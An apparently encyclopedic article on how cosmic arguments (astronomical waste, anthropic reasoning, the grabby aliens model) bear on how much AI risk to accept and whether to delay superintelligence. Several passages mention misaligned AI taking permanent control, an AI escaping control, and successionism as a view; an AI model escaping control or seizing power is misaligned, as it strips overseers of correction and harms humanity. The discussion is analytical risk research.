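# Cosmic-scale value theories and how much AI risk to accept

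## How claims about the universe enter decisions about AI

Some arguments about how fast to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and how much risk of disaster to accept in doing so, rest on claims about the universe as a whole. These include claims about how much of space humanity could settle, whether alien civilizations would settle it if humanity doesn't, and whether intelligence or its machine successors have a cosmic role. Some people who hold such views conclude that the size of humanity's possible future justifies a very long delay for safety, while others expect competitors to fill the universe and conclude that humanity should hurry.

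Suppose a government or a company could either launch a very powerful AI system today, with a probability r₀ of irreversible failure, or wait while safety researchers reduce that probability to r₁. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares this choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Surgery may kill the patient at once, the disease will eventually kill the patient if untreated, and a more skillful surgeon may become available later. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the more familiar one with Russian roulette, where a person who declines to play loses nothing. AI may arrive through many small steps with no single launch date, but he expects the main considerations to carry over from the simplified case.

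Bostrom's paper covers only what he calls mundane considerations, such as death rates and quality of life. He leaves "arcane" considerations for later work, although he thinks they are relevant and important. These include aliens, reasoning from one's own existence, and unusual theories of rational choice. Cosmic arguments about AI fall almost entirely into this second group.

### What failure means and how much there is to lose

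An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition comes from earlier work that *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) draws on. Safety researchers worry most about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. Such a system might kill everyone. It might also leave people alive but take permanent control of everything beyond their daily lives, which would be an existential catastrophe under the second part of the definition.

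Physics sets an upper limit on how much potential there is to lose. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for the region that anything leaving Earth now could ever reach. Its radius is about 16.5 billion light years, compared with 46.4 billion for the observable universe, so it has about 4.5 percent of the observable universe's volume ((16.5 ÷ 46.4)³ ≈ 0.045).

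That 4.5 percent still holds around 20 billion galaxies by Ord's estimate. Spacecraft travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of this region's volume. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or roughly one part in 5 billion of the volume. All these figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the density of dark energy (the unknown energy behind the accelerating expansion of the universe) stays constant. Ord does not regard this as settled, and if the acceleration did not last, the number of reachable galaxies might be unlimited.

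Physical facts don't settle whose interests count. On an impersonal view, future people count in full, including those who will exist only if we act in a certain way. Extinction is then so bad mainly because it prevents all future lives, including those in other galaxies. On a person-affecting view, an act matters only for how it affects people who exist now or will exist anyway. Extinction is still terrible on this view, because it kills everyone alive, but the loss is far smaller. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated it at perhaps 40 years of life, on average, for each of the six billion people then living.

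The two views also differ about delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom treats these deaths as a disadvantage of waiting in his 2026 paper, since a successful superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might cure disease and aging. These deaths are central for someone who holds a person-affecting view. Someone who holds an impersonal view also counts them, but weighs them against a future containing vastly more people.

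### When waiting is better

A short calculation can compare all of these considerations. It sets the value of launching now and succeeding at 1 and measures everything else against that.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r₀ | Probability of irreversible failure if the launch happens now |
| r₁ | Probability of irreversible failure if the launch happens after the wait |
| b | Fallback value: the value of what happens if the AI transition fails, as a fraction of the value of success |
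| c | Delay cost: the share of the value of success that a later launch gives up |

Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − r₀ and yields 1; it fails with probability r₀ and yields b. Its expected value is

(1 − r₀) + r₀b = 1 − r₀(1 − b).

After a wait, success is worth only 1 − c, but it is more likely. The expected value of waiting is

(1 − r₁)(1 − c) + r₁b = 1 − r₁(1 − b) − c(1 − r₁).

Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better when

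**(r₀ − r₁)(1 − b) > c(1 − r₁).**

The left side is the benefit of waiting, which is the drop in the probability of failure multiplied by how much worse failure is than success. The right side is the loss from delay multiplied by the probability of success after the wait, because a delay loses nothing if the later launch fails anyway. The two sides match a distinction in the entry *Astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Strictly speaking, astronomical waste is the loss from expanding into space later, and the entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the much larger loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly. Writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the larger loss.

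For example, if waiting lowers the risk from 10 to 8 percent and failure leaves nothing of value (b = 0), waiting is better when it reduces the value of success by less than 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2 percent.

The inequality depends on two assumptions. One is that waiting lowers the risk. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less scrupulous groups, or computing hardware might keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards more sudden and dangerous. If r₁ is no lower than r₀ and failure is worse than success, the left side is zero or negative, so waiting has no benefit.

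The other assumption is that the fallback value does not depend on the delay. It might, because an AI built after decades of safety research could turn out misaligned and still treat people better than one built in haste. If the fallback value is b₀ for launching now and b₁ for launching later, waiting is better when r₀(1 − b₀) − r₁(1 − b₁) exceeds c(1 − r₁). The simpler version is adequate as long as b₀ and b₁ are close.

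A pandemic or a nuclear war could end civilization during the wait for safer AI, so c, the loss from delay, should include the risk of such catastrophes. A 1 percent chance of one that would leave nothing of value during the wait raises c by about one percentage point. For someone who holds an impersonal view, this can easily be the largest part of c, because the affectable universe shrinks so slowly.

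Of the four quantities, b is the easiest to misjudge, because failure isn't always worth zero. It would be worth zero if AI killed everyone and left a dead universe, but b would be negative if a misaligned AI filled space with suffering, which would be worse than leaving it empty. In the example above, a fallback value of −1 would double the acceptable loss from delay to about 4.3 percent. b could also be close to 1, if what replaced humanity were nearly as good as what humanity would have built. If b were greater than 1, the left side would turn negative and lowering the risk of "failure" would be a loss.

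### Reasoning from one's own existence

Some estimates of these quantities depend on how common civilizations are and how long they last. The only known example is our own, and it is a biased sample. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, introduces this problem with an analogy from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. If every fish in a catch is longer than six inches, that is weak evidence about the sizes of fish in the pond when the net cannot hold smaller ones. Similarly, people will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, whether life is common in the universe or extremely rare.

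An anthropic assumption is a rule for what a person should infer from her existence and her observations. Arguments about the cosmos often use two such rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were picked at random from the observers who exist in a chosen class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she should give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like her exist. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* explains that the idea behind SIA is that a universe with more people is more likely to contain any particular person.

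LessWrong's *Self-Indication Assumption* illustrates the difference between SSA and SIA with a coin toss in which heads creates one observer and tails creates two. Someone wakes up knowing only this. Under SSA, she assigns heads a probability of 1/2, since she would have found herself awake either way. Under SIA, she assigns heads a probability of 1/3, since tails creates twice as many observers.

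Now suppose the rooms are numbered in order of creation, and she learns that she is in room 1. This was certain if the coin landed heads and had a probability of 1/2 if it landed tails. An SSA reasoner therefore raises her probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, while an SIA reasoner raises hers from 1/3 to 1/2.

If the rooms are replaced with places in the sequence of all humans who will ever live, the SSA calculation becomes the doomsday argument. People who find themselves early in the sequence should then shift their beliefs towards a short sequence, in which humanity dies out fairly soon. Under SIA, the extra weight on large populations cancels this shift. SSA also requires a choice of reference class, and the answer can depend on whether that class includes only humans, all intelligent beings, or the digital minds that an advanced civilization might create.

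### Choosing when there may be copies

Theories of rational choice also differ on how facts about distant places matter to a decision. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for, such as the choices of exact copies of the agent elsewhere.

In one thought experiment, a woman and her exact copy are in separate sealed rooms, each with a button. Each can press her button to get $1 or leave it alone to send $3 to the other, and each cares only about her own money. A follower of causal decision theory presses, because her choice cannot affect what she receives from the other room and pressing adds $1 in any case. A follower of evidential decision theory doesn't press, because she reasons that her copy will almost certainly do whatever she does, so she should expect $1 if she presses and $3 if she doesn't.

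Identical copies of a person may exist elsewhere in the universe. Observations suggest that the universe is flat or nearly so, and therefore very large or infinite, and in a large enough universe every arrangement of matter recurs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* quotes an estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that puts the nearest identical copy of any person about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ meters away. No signal could cross that distance, so the copies make no difference to a causal reasoner. An evidential reasoner can treat her choice as settling what many copies do. She then has reason to act as if she lived in a world where her copies are numerous and influential, even if she thinks such worlds fairly unlikely.

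### Four places where a cosmic claim can enter

**The size of the stakes.** Because the inequality measures everything against the value of success, the absolute size of the future drops out of it. Multiplying all the values by a trillion leaves the comparison unchanged. Size matters when different parts of the value respond differently to delay. Say that success is worth L to people alive now and V through the settlement of space, and that waiting costs a share c₁ of L and c₂ of V. The overall delay cost is then

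c = (Lc₁ + Vc₂) ÷ (L + V),

and as V grows, c approaches c₂. The argument that a vast future calls for patience works in this way, since c₂ may be tiny. Cosmological natural selection, the physicist Lee Smolin's hypothesis that universes reproduce through black holes with small changes in their physical constants, would add to V if intelligent life helped them to reproduce. Critics who think that cosmic numbers cannot guide a choice object to letting V dominate the calculation at all.

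Person-affecting views raise the delay cost, c, by removing most or all of V, which leaves the deaths of people now alive as the main loss from waiting. Other civilizations could also raise c if they are expanding and each year of delay lets them take space that humanity would have settled.

Some people expect aliens to use the universe anyway if humanity fails, which raises the fallback value, b, to the extent that the aliens would use it well. Bostrom noted in a footnote to his 2003 paper that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that other civilizations won't have settled much of it first. Estimates of how much of the universe aliens would take come mainly from the economist Robin Hanson's model of grabby civilizations, which expand fast, endure, visibly change the space they hold, and keep others from arising there. Successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity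 would be acceptable or good, also raises b, because it places value on the machines themselves.

**The probability of failure.** The doomsday argument raises the estimated risk for people who reason with SSA, and SIA can raise it as well. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that grabby civilizations leave less room for young ones like ours, so SIA favors worlds in which few civilizations become grabby. This suggests that humanity probably will not become grabby either. But a misaligned AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would count as grabby in that model, so the result does not translate directly into a risk of misalignment.

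A higher probability of failure does not automatically favor waiting. If an argument raises r₀ (the risk without waiting) and r₁ (the risk after waiting) by the same amount, the benefit of waiting stays the same and the expected loss from delay falls slightly. If it doubles both risks, the benefit doubles. If it implies that civilizations nearly always fail whatever precautions they take, both risks are close to 1, so there is almost no gap between them and waiting can achieve little.

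## The view that a vast future calls for patience

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that the risk of humanity never settling space matters far more than how soon it does. Stars are burning fuel that a spacefaring civilization could use, so each year of delay wastes some of it. Bostrom calculates how large this waste is, but concludes that this reason for haste should hardly affect what people do.

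### How many lives a delay costs

Bostrom's calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes that future people could live as minds running on computers. He takes the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars. Computers built around each star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. The number of minds that could exist at once is therefore

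10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is around 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a computer could be a person, he gives a second estimate with 10 billion biological humans around each star. That gives 10²³ people alive at once and a loss of more than 10 trillion lives per second.

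Bostrom also cites a much larger estimate from a 2002 paper by the astronomer Milan Ćirković. *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a longer version of that paper, starts from the light of all the stars in the supercluster, about 10¹² times the Sun's output. Physics sets a minimum energy for processing one bit of information, and at the present temperature of space, a century of this light could process about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits. Ćirković assumes that a civilization could use a tenth of the energy and that a human being amounts to 10²³ bits. The result is 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century. Bostrom objects that no known technology comes close to using energy this efficiently.

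Ćirković concludes that humanity should start settling space early. He imagines a civilization whose astronomers believe it can keep expanding forever, so nobody sees any reason to rush into space. Then they discover that the expansion of their universe is accelerating, which limits both how far they can travel and how long they can keep computing. Ćirković thinks humanity has recently made the same discovery. He warns that if humanity is too conservative about settling space, it could lose a substantial fraction of everything it might have experienced.

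His own figures suggest the fraction is tiny. He puts the ordinary matter in the supercluster at 10¹⁵ times the mass of the Sun. A century of starlight carries about 7 parts in 10¹⁵ of the energy contained in that matter. Most of that energy may be unusable, but even if a civilization could use only a thousandth of it, a century's delay would waste less than 1 part in 100 billion of the usable energy.

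### Why a small cut in risk outweighs a long delay

Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can influence last years or decades. Bostrom therefore concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He doesn't show the steps, but a useful lifetime of a billion years reproduces the figure:

- A billion years is 10 million centuries. At 10³⁸ lives per century, the whole future contains 10⁴⁵ lives.
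- One percentage point of extra probability that this future happens is worth 10⁴³ lives.
- Losing 10⁴³ lives to delay would take 100,000 centuries, or 10 million years.

The number of lives per century cancels out, so the result is the same for 10²³ biological humans as for 10³⁸ digital ones. This helps because estimates of the size of the future vary enormously. Newberry reports in *How many lives does the future hold* that Bostrom's 2014 update gave at least 10³⁵ human lives over the entire future, or at least 10⁵⁸ with digital people.

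The argument assumes that value keeps growing with the number of good lives, wherever and whenever people live them. Bostrom points out that non-utilitarians can hold this view too, since someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty could also want more of them. He thinks the argument still works with some discounting of future goods. But it would fail with a constant discount rate of 1 percent a year. Each year of delay would then lose about 1 percent of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point would justify only about one year of waiting.

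The case for patience also depends on an impersonal view, since people who care only about those already alive must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people will die of old age before the benefits arrive. Some critics distrust any reasoning that multiplies tiny probabilities by huge values, but the probabilities need not be tiny if AI carries a risk of several percent and a pause would noticeably reduce it.

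### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

The affectable universe now has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year because the expansion of space is accelerating. A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the affectable universe loses about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or 1 part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to 1 in 5 billion.

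Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, considers whether the loss of entire galaxies each year calls for a "grand strategy of haste". He rejects the idea because what matters is how small the loss is relative to the whole. His later paper on the limits of the universe shows how slowly the losses build up:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
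| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but 55 of about 20 billion galaxies |

The last 55 galaxies, including our own, stay within reach because gravity holds them together. The percentages are much the same for any spacecraft travelling faster than about 2 percent of the speed of light.

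On these figures, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 50 million years, five times Bostrom's estimate. A ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of failure by more than about 1 in 500 million and had no other drawbacks. Ord adds that a one-year delay would also be worthwhile if it improved what humanity did in each galaxy by 1 part in 5 billion.

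The starlight that escapes while a civilization waits need not add much to the loss from delay. Stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, while matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as light. A civilization that could exploit this process, or something similar, would lose only a small share of its potential energy supply by letting the stars burn. The smallest stars will in any case burn for trillions of years.

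Energy might even be more useful later. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and in 500 billion years the background temperature of space should be about a trillionth of what it is today. The same store of energy could then support a trillion times as much computing. Ord treats this as an upper limit, because hardware may not work reliably at such low temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have questioned the strategy of saving energy for later.

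If dark energy became denser over time, the expansion of space would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and time itself might end at a definite date. Ord points out that an ambitious civilization would then have to be less patient. Even so, a ten-year delay would matter little unless that date were very close.

### Delay without giving up superintelligence

Permanently giving up superintelligence would be very different from delaying it. The case for patience depends on humanity eventually settling space and using it well, which may require superintelligence. People can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, and more capable minds could better answer the questions facing a civilization with billions of galaxies. Without such minds, that civilization would also be defenseless against any more advanced one it met.

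How much humanity would lose by never building superintelligence depends on what people could achieve without it. Given millions of years, huge numbers of people working together might slowly do much of what a superintelligence would do quickly, especially if dissatisfied groups could always leave and try another way of living. But they might end up in a rigid or oppressive society and never escape it. Suppose a future without superintelligence would be a tenth as good as success with it, and that failure would leave nothing of value. A permanent ban would then be the better choice only if building superintelligence had more than a 90 percent chance of failure, even after all possible preparation.

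A supporter of patience can therefore favor strict limits now and superintelligence later. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, for example, proposes preventing uncontrollable superintelligence, "at least for a while", and building many other forms of AI in the meantime. Another plan is to use one of the first very powerful systems to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Developers would have to make that system safe for a single limited task, and humanity could then take as long as it needed to work out how to give AI broader goals. But whoever controlled that system would have extraordinary power and could misuse it, even if humanity survived.

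### Whether surviving is enough

*Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from the research organization Forethought, takes up this problem. The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell set out its central model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They treat the expected value of the long-term future as roughly

S × F,

where S ("Surviving") is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and F ("Flourishing") is how good the future will be on average if it does. A score of 100 percent on F means the best future that could realistically happen. S covers more than extinction, because a takeover by AI that fills space with worthless things would also count as a failure to survive.

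In their main example, S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, so the future is worth 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001, while raising F by one point adds 0.008, or eight times as much. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional improvements. Removing 1 percent of the gap between S and its maximum adds 0.0002, and doing the same for F adds 0.0072, which is 36 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on the starting values:

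| S | F | Gain from one more point of F, compared with one more point of S | Gain from closing 1% of the gap in F, compared with S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 8 times | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 times | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 99 times | 9,801 times |

For someone who expects AI to destroy almost everything of value, raising the chance of survival can instead matter more than improving the quality of the future. If the chance of survival (S) is 10 percent and the quality of the future given survival (F) is 50 percent, an extra point of survival is worth five times as much as an extra point of quality. MacAskill accepts in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely.

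MacAskill and Trammell also argue that S and F are linked. Suppose the world were equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. F would average 10 percent. But if someone prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there would be a 95 percent chance that the world was badly run, because most catastrophes occur in badly run worlds. The future that person saved would be worth, on average, only 1.9 percent of the best one.

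Work on the quality of the future attracts less attention than work on survival, partly because people already have strong reasons to want to survive. MacAskill and Trammell calculate that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Few people feel as strongly about how their descendants will use other star systems. MacAskill and Trammell estimate that quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, but also 10 to 100 times harder to improve, so these factors roughly cancel. They also think the problem of quality is about 100 times larger, so their estimates imply that it is a much higher priority. They conclude only that it is at least in the same range of priority, which seems sensible because the difficulty of making progress is their least certain estimate. *The case for trying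 to make good futures better* goes further and ranks extra work on quality above extra work on existential risk.

This view changes which AI risks take priority. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* criticizes the common belief that everything depends on whether developers can align AI. An aligned AI that obeyed a dictator could lock in a poor future just as firmly as a misaligned one. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill accordingly emphasizes the risk of coups by people who control advanced AI. Such systems might be loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, or a small group might have exclusive access to their military and strategic abilities. He also wants more work on who may claim resources in space, what rights AI systems should have, and what values developers should give them. Better values could help even if alignment failed, because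 an AI that escaped control might still produce a fairly good future. This would raise b, the fallback value in the earlier calculation.

Waiting can also be worthwhile if it makes a successful future better. Suppose a pause leaves the probability of failure unchanged and failure is worth nothing. If the extra time raises the value of success by a share g, and the delay loses a share c, waiting is better when (1 + g)(1 − c) > 1. If the only loss from a ten-year delay comes from galaxies receding, c is about 2 in a billion, so almost any improvement would justify the pause and almost any deterioration would make it a mistake.

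MacAskill favors slowing down an intelligence explosion, a period when AI speeds up AI research so much that AI abilities grow extremely fast. One way is for a leading country to build a large advantage and then use it to slow down at the most dangerous stage. That would lower the risk of an accident, but it could leave one government with overwhelming power. He therefore prefers versions that divide power among several companies, a coalition of democracies or a global project. Someone concerned only with survival would have less reason to insist on dividing power.

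### The dangers of waiting

The largest expected loss from any realistic pause is likely to come from the risk of some other disaster in the meantime. Ćirković recognized this problem in 2002 and argued that civilizations are most vulnerable before they spread into space. How serious it is depends on the risk from causes other than AI. MacAskill cites three estimates for this century: expert forecasters in one survey put the risk of human extinction at 1 percent, the forecasting site Metaculus put it at 4 percent, and Ord put all existential risk at 16 percent. Spread evenly over the century, the lowest and highest estimates come to about 0.01 and 0.17 percent a year. All three include the risk from AI, so the risk from everything else should be lower.

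On these figures, a ten-year pause might reduce the future's value by up to 0.1 percent on the lowest estimate and 1.7 percent on the highest. If it lowered the risk from AI from 10 to 8 percent, it would be worthwhile on either estimate. A hundred-year pause with the same benefit would not be worthwhile if the other risks over that period were anywhere near 16 percent.

Bostrom's 10 million years is therefore better understood as a measure of how much safety is worth than as a recommended wait. To survive that long with less than a 1 percent chance of disaster, a civilization would have to keep its risk below about 1 in 10 million per century. People can lower some of these risks during a pause, for instance by stockpiling protective equipment or installing ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air. Settling other planets would also help against many disasters, though probably less against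 a misaligned AI that could also travel through space.

A pause could also become permanent. Enforcing one might require governments to monitor computer chips and researchers around the world, and the officials in charge could come to depend on the powers this gave them. Even a small chance of permanence could outweigh the safety gained. If that chance were 5 percent, and a future without superintelligence were worth a tenth as much as success, the expected loss from delay would rise by 4.5 percentage points, which is more than the benefit of cutting the risk from AI from 10 to 8 percent.

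There is no good estimate of this probability. Rivalry between countries and the wealth that advanced AI could bring make a pause more likely to end too soon. To avoid permanence, MacAskill proposes that important new laws and institutions expire unless governments renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years, and the satellite organization Intelsat, which began under interim agreements. Talks on a permanent arrangement started five years later, and it took effect four years after that. An expiry date would make a permanent pause less likely, but the pause could then expire before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely. Countries that expected it to end could also spend it preparing to race.

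## How the grabby aliens model works and how far to trust it

The case for patience depends on the reachable galaxies staying empty and available until the expansion of space carries them away, but other civilizations could take them sooner. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate how many such civilizations exist and when humanity would meet them. They start from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early in the history of the universe. They explain this by proposing that expanding civilizations will soon leave no empty space where anyone could appear later.

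### Hard steps and the power law

A hard step is a stage in the evolution of advanced life that is expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never get past even one. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea in 1983, and in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) he describes such steps as "against the odds within the allowed time".

Suppose that intelligent life requires three hard steps, each of which would take 500 billion years on average, and that a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years. Each step alone would have about a 1 in 100 chance of happening in that time, so the chance of all three is about 1 in a million. They must also happen in the right order, which is one of six possible orders, so the chance falls to about 1 in 6 million. If the planet stayed habitable for twice as long, each step would have a 2 in 100 chance, and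 the chance of completing all three would be 2³ = 8 times higher. In general, the chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is proportional to

Tⁿ.

With six hard steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times more likely, and multiplying it by ten makes success a million times more likely.

Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since the 1950s. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and each would on average take far longer than a lifetime to occur. About 40 percent of people develop cancer anyway, because a body has some 30 trillion cells where it could start. The timing of cancers follows the power law.

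Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n. On the rare planets where every hard step happens in time, the n steps divide the habitable period into n + 1 parts that are roughly equal on average, even if some steps are much harder than others. The final part is the time left after the last step. Earth should support complex life for about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Setting 5.4 ÷ (n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives n ≈ 3.9. Life first appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and if that was also a hard step, the same formula gives n ≈ 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.

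### Why humans look early

The Sun will last about 10 billion years in total. About 95 percent of stars last longer, and the smallest red dwarfs, which are dim stars, can last up to 20 trillion years. If their planets stay habitable for roughly as long, the power law implies that nearly all civilizations should appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. But humans appeared on a short-lived planet only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

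Hanson and colleagues calculate how early humanity would rank among all advanced life if no civilization interfered with any other. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are among the earliest 1 percent in almost every version of the calculation. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years and advanced life requires six hard steps, humans are still among the earliest 11 percent.

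Grabby civilizations would explain this, because no other civilization can arise in the space they hold. Any civilization that sees an empty sky, as humans do, must therefore have appeared before grabby civilizations filled the universe. Among the civilizations that appear before then and see an empty sky, humanity's date is ordinary.

A simpler explanation is that red dwarf planets are uninhabitable. They orbit so close to their stars that many have one side always in daylight, and flares may strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems rule out such planets only if advanced life must develop much as it did on Earth. Life on ocean worlds might avoid most of the problems, whereas a deadline would apply no matter how life evolved.

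The model doesn't require most civilizations to expand. On Earth, species and cultures that move into empty territory tend to leave more descendants, so the habit of expanding spreads regardless of motive. Even a few civilizations that behave this way could end up holding most of the universe.

### Three parameters and their results

| Parameter | What it controls | Data used to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
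| Power, n | How steeply the rate of new grabby civilizations rises over time | The timing of major events in Earth's history |
| Timescale, k | How early, and therefore how densely, they appear | Humanity's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang |
| Speed, s | How fast their frontiers move | The absence of visible alien territory |

To estimate the timescale, Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations arise. They argue that this date is informative even if humanity never becomes grabby. They compare it to standing on a strange planet and judging, from how things bounce, that you could jump 1.3 meters instead of the usual 0.5. You would learn something about the planet's gravity even if you never jumped.

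In the model's simulations, grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Even 30 million galaxies is well under 1 percent of the about 20 billion in the affectable universe. If the model is right, other civilizations will take most of what humanity could otherwise reach, which affects both the fallback value and the delay cost.

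The model is also discouraging for the search for alien signals. Suppose grabby civilizations develop from quieter ones that last about a million years each. With n = 6, we should expect another quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilizations outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. We should expect one to be active there now only if the ratio exceeds 10 million to one. At ratios that high, a civilization like ours would almost never go on to expand, so optimism about finding aliens nearby conflicts with optimism about humanity's future.

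### Why the sky can look empty

If aliens hold nearly half the universe, their territory ought to be visible. In the model, a typical visible territory would cover far more of the sky than the full moon. But a civilization that expands at close to the speed of light arrives soon after its light does. Ignoring the expansion of space, light from a civilization that starts a billion light years away reaches Earth after a billion years. If the civilization expands at half the speed of light, its frontier arrives a billion years after that, but at 99 percent of light speed it arrives only about 10 million years after. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *Once we can see them, it's too late* that a search could succeed only between the arrival of the light and the arrival of the frontier, because afterwards nobody like us would be here to look.

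The physicist S. Jay Olson had been developing models of expanding civilizations since 2015. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) uses a formula for the strength of this selection effect. An expanding civilization would already have arrived from a share v³ of the places and times from which light could have reached Earth by now, where v is its speed as a fraction of light speed. At half the speed of light that share is 12.5 percent, so most expanding civilizations whose light had reached us would be visible in the sky. At 90 percent the share is 73 percent, and at 99 percent it is 97 percent.

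An empty sky is therefore much less surprising if aliens expand fast. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of light speed fit the observations poorly, and conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. This estimate assumes that such civilizations are common and that astronomers would have noticed their territory.

### How the answer depends on anthropic assumptions

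In 2022 Tristan Cook rebuilt the model for the Center on Long-Term Risk with explicit uncertainty about eight quantities. These included the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time any planet stays habitable and the share of civilizations that become grabby. Cook then compared what different anthropic assumptions imply.

Under SIA, the affectable universe almost certainly contains many grabby civilizations. SIA gives more weight to universes with more observers like us, so it favors those where civilizations are common, as long as the grabby ones still leave room for ours.

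Under SSA, Cook is about 85 percent confident that humanity is alone in the observable universe. With two other sets of starting assumptions about how easily life evolves, the probability is 64 or 92 percent. SSA favors worlds in which humanity is typical of its reference class, which here is all civilizations that have not yet expanded. Humanity would be typical if expanding aliens set a deadline, but also if all habitable planets were short-lived, even without aliens.

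The SSA result therefore depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. Cook says that anyone who is certain that they can should expect grabby civilizations under SSA too, but his calculations show a weaker shift. In one version, he uses very broad starting assumptions but requires the longest habitable period to be at least 30 billion years. The probability that we are alone is 59 percent in that version, or 40 percent if alien territory could be in view without our having noticed it.

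Cook prefers to ask which world people should act as if they live in, given that exact copies of them may be making the same choice elsewhere. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare should act as if there are many grabby civilizations, because that world contains more copies whose choices matter. Someone who cares about average welfare should act as if there are few or none, because one civilization's choices then affect a larger share of everyone who ever lives. Trade or war between civilizations could change either answer.

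Cook also suspects an error in the original argument, which changes the group it compares humans with. It estimates the number of hard steps by comparing humans with observers on planets that last about as long as Earth, but it concludes that humans are early by comparing them with all civilizations, including those on much longer-lived planets. If the comparison is always with planets like Earth, humans are not especially early, because star formation is winding down and such planets will produce all their civilizations within about 50 billion years. If it is always with all civilizations, our presence on a short-lived planet is strong evidence that hard steps are few or that long-lived planets are uninhabitable, either of which would largely remove the puzzle.

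Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that the original paper already accepts that few hard steps or short-lived planets could also explain why humanity appeared when it did. A deadline prevents advanced life from appearing late on long-lived planets, which makes it less surprising that we live on a short-lived one. A weaker effect remains, since raising the maximum lifetime a hundredfold makes planets like Earth about ten times rarer among habitable planets. Hanson also objected that Cook's main starting assumptions put the longest habitable period at around 10 billion years, when the median planet lasts about 5 trillion.

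Hanson's reply shows that many hard steps, long-lived planets and a deadline are compatible, but not that this combination is more likely than a universe with lifeless red dwarfs and no deadline.

The kind of star we orbit is evidence against the deadline. About three-quarters of stars are red dwarfs, but the Sun is not. A universe-wide cut-off, such as the arrival of grabby aliens, can explain why we live so early but not why we orbit a star like the Sun. *Solar Hegemony*, by the astronomer David Kipping (2025), tests how well different hypotheses predict both facts. The hypothesis that small stars have no observers does about 70 times better than a cut-off.

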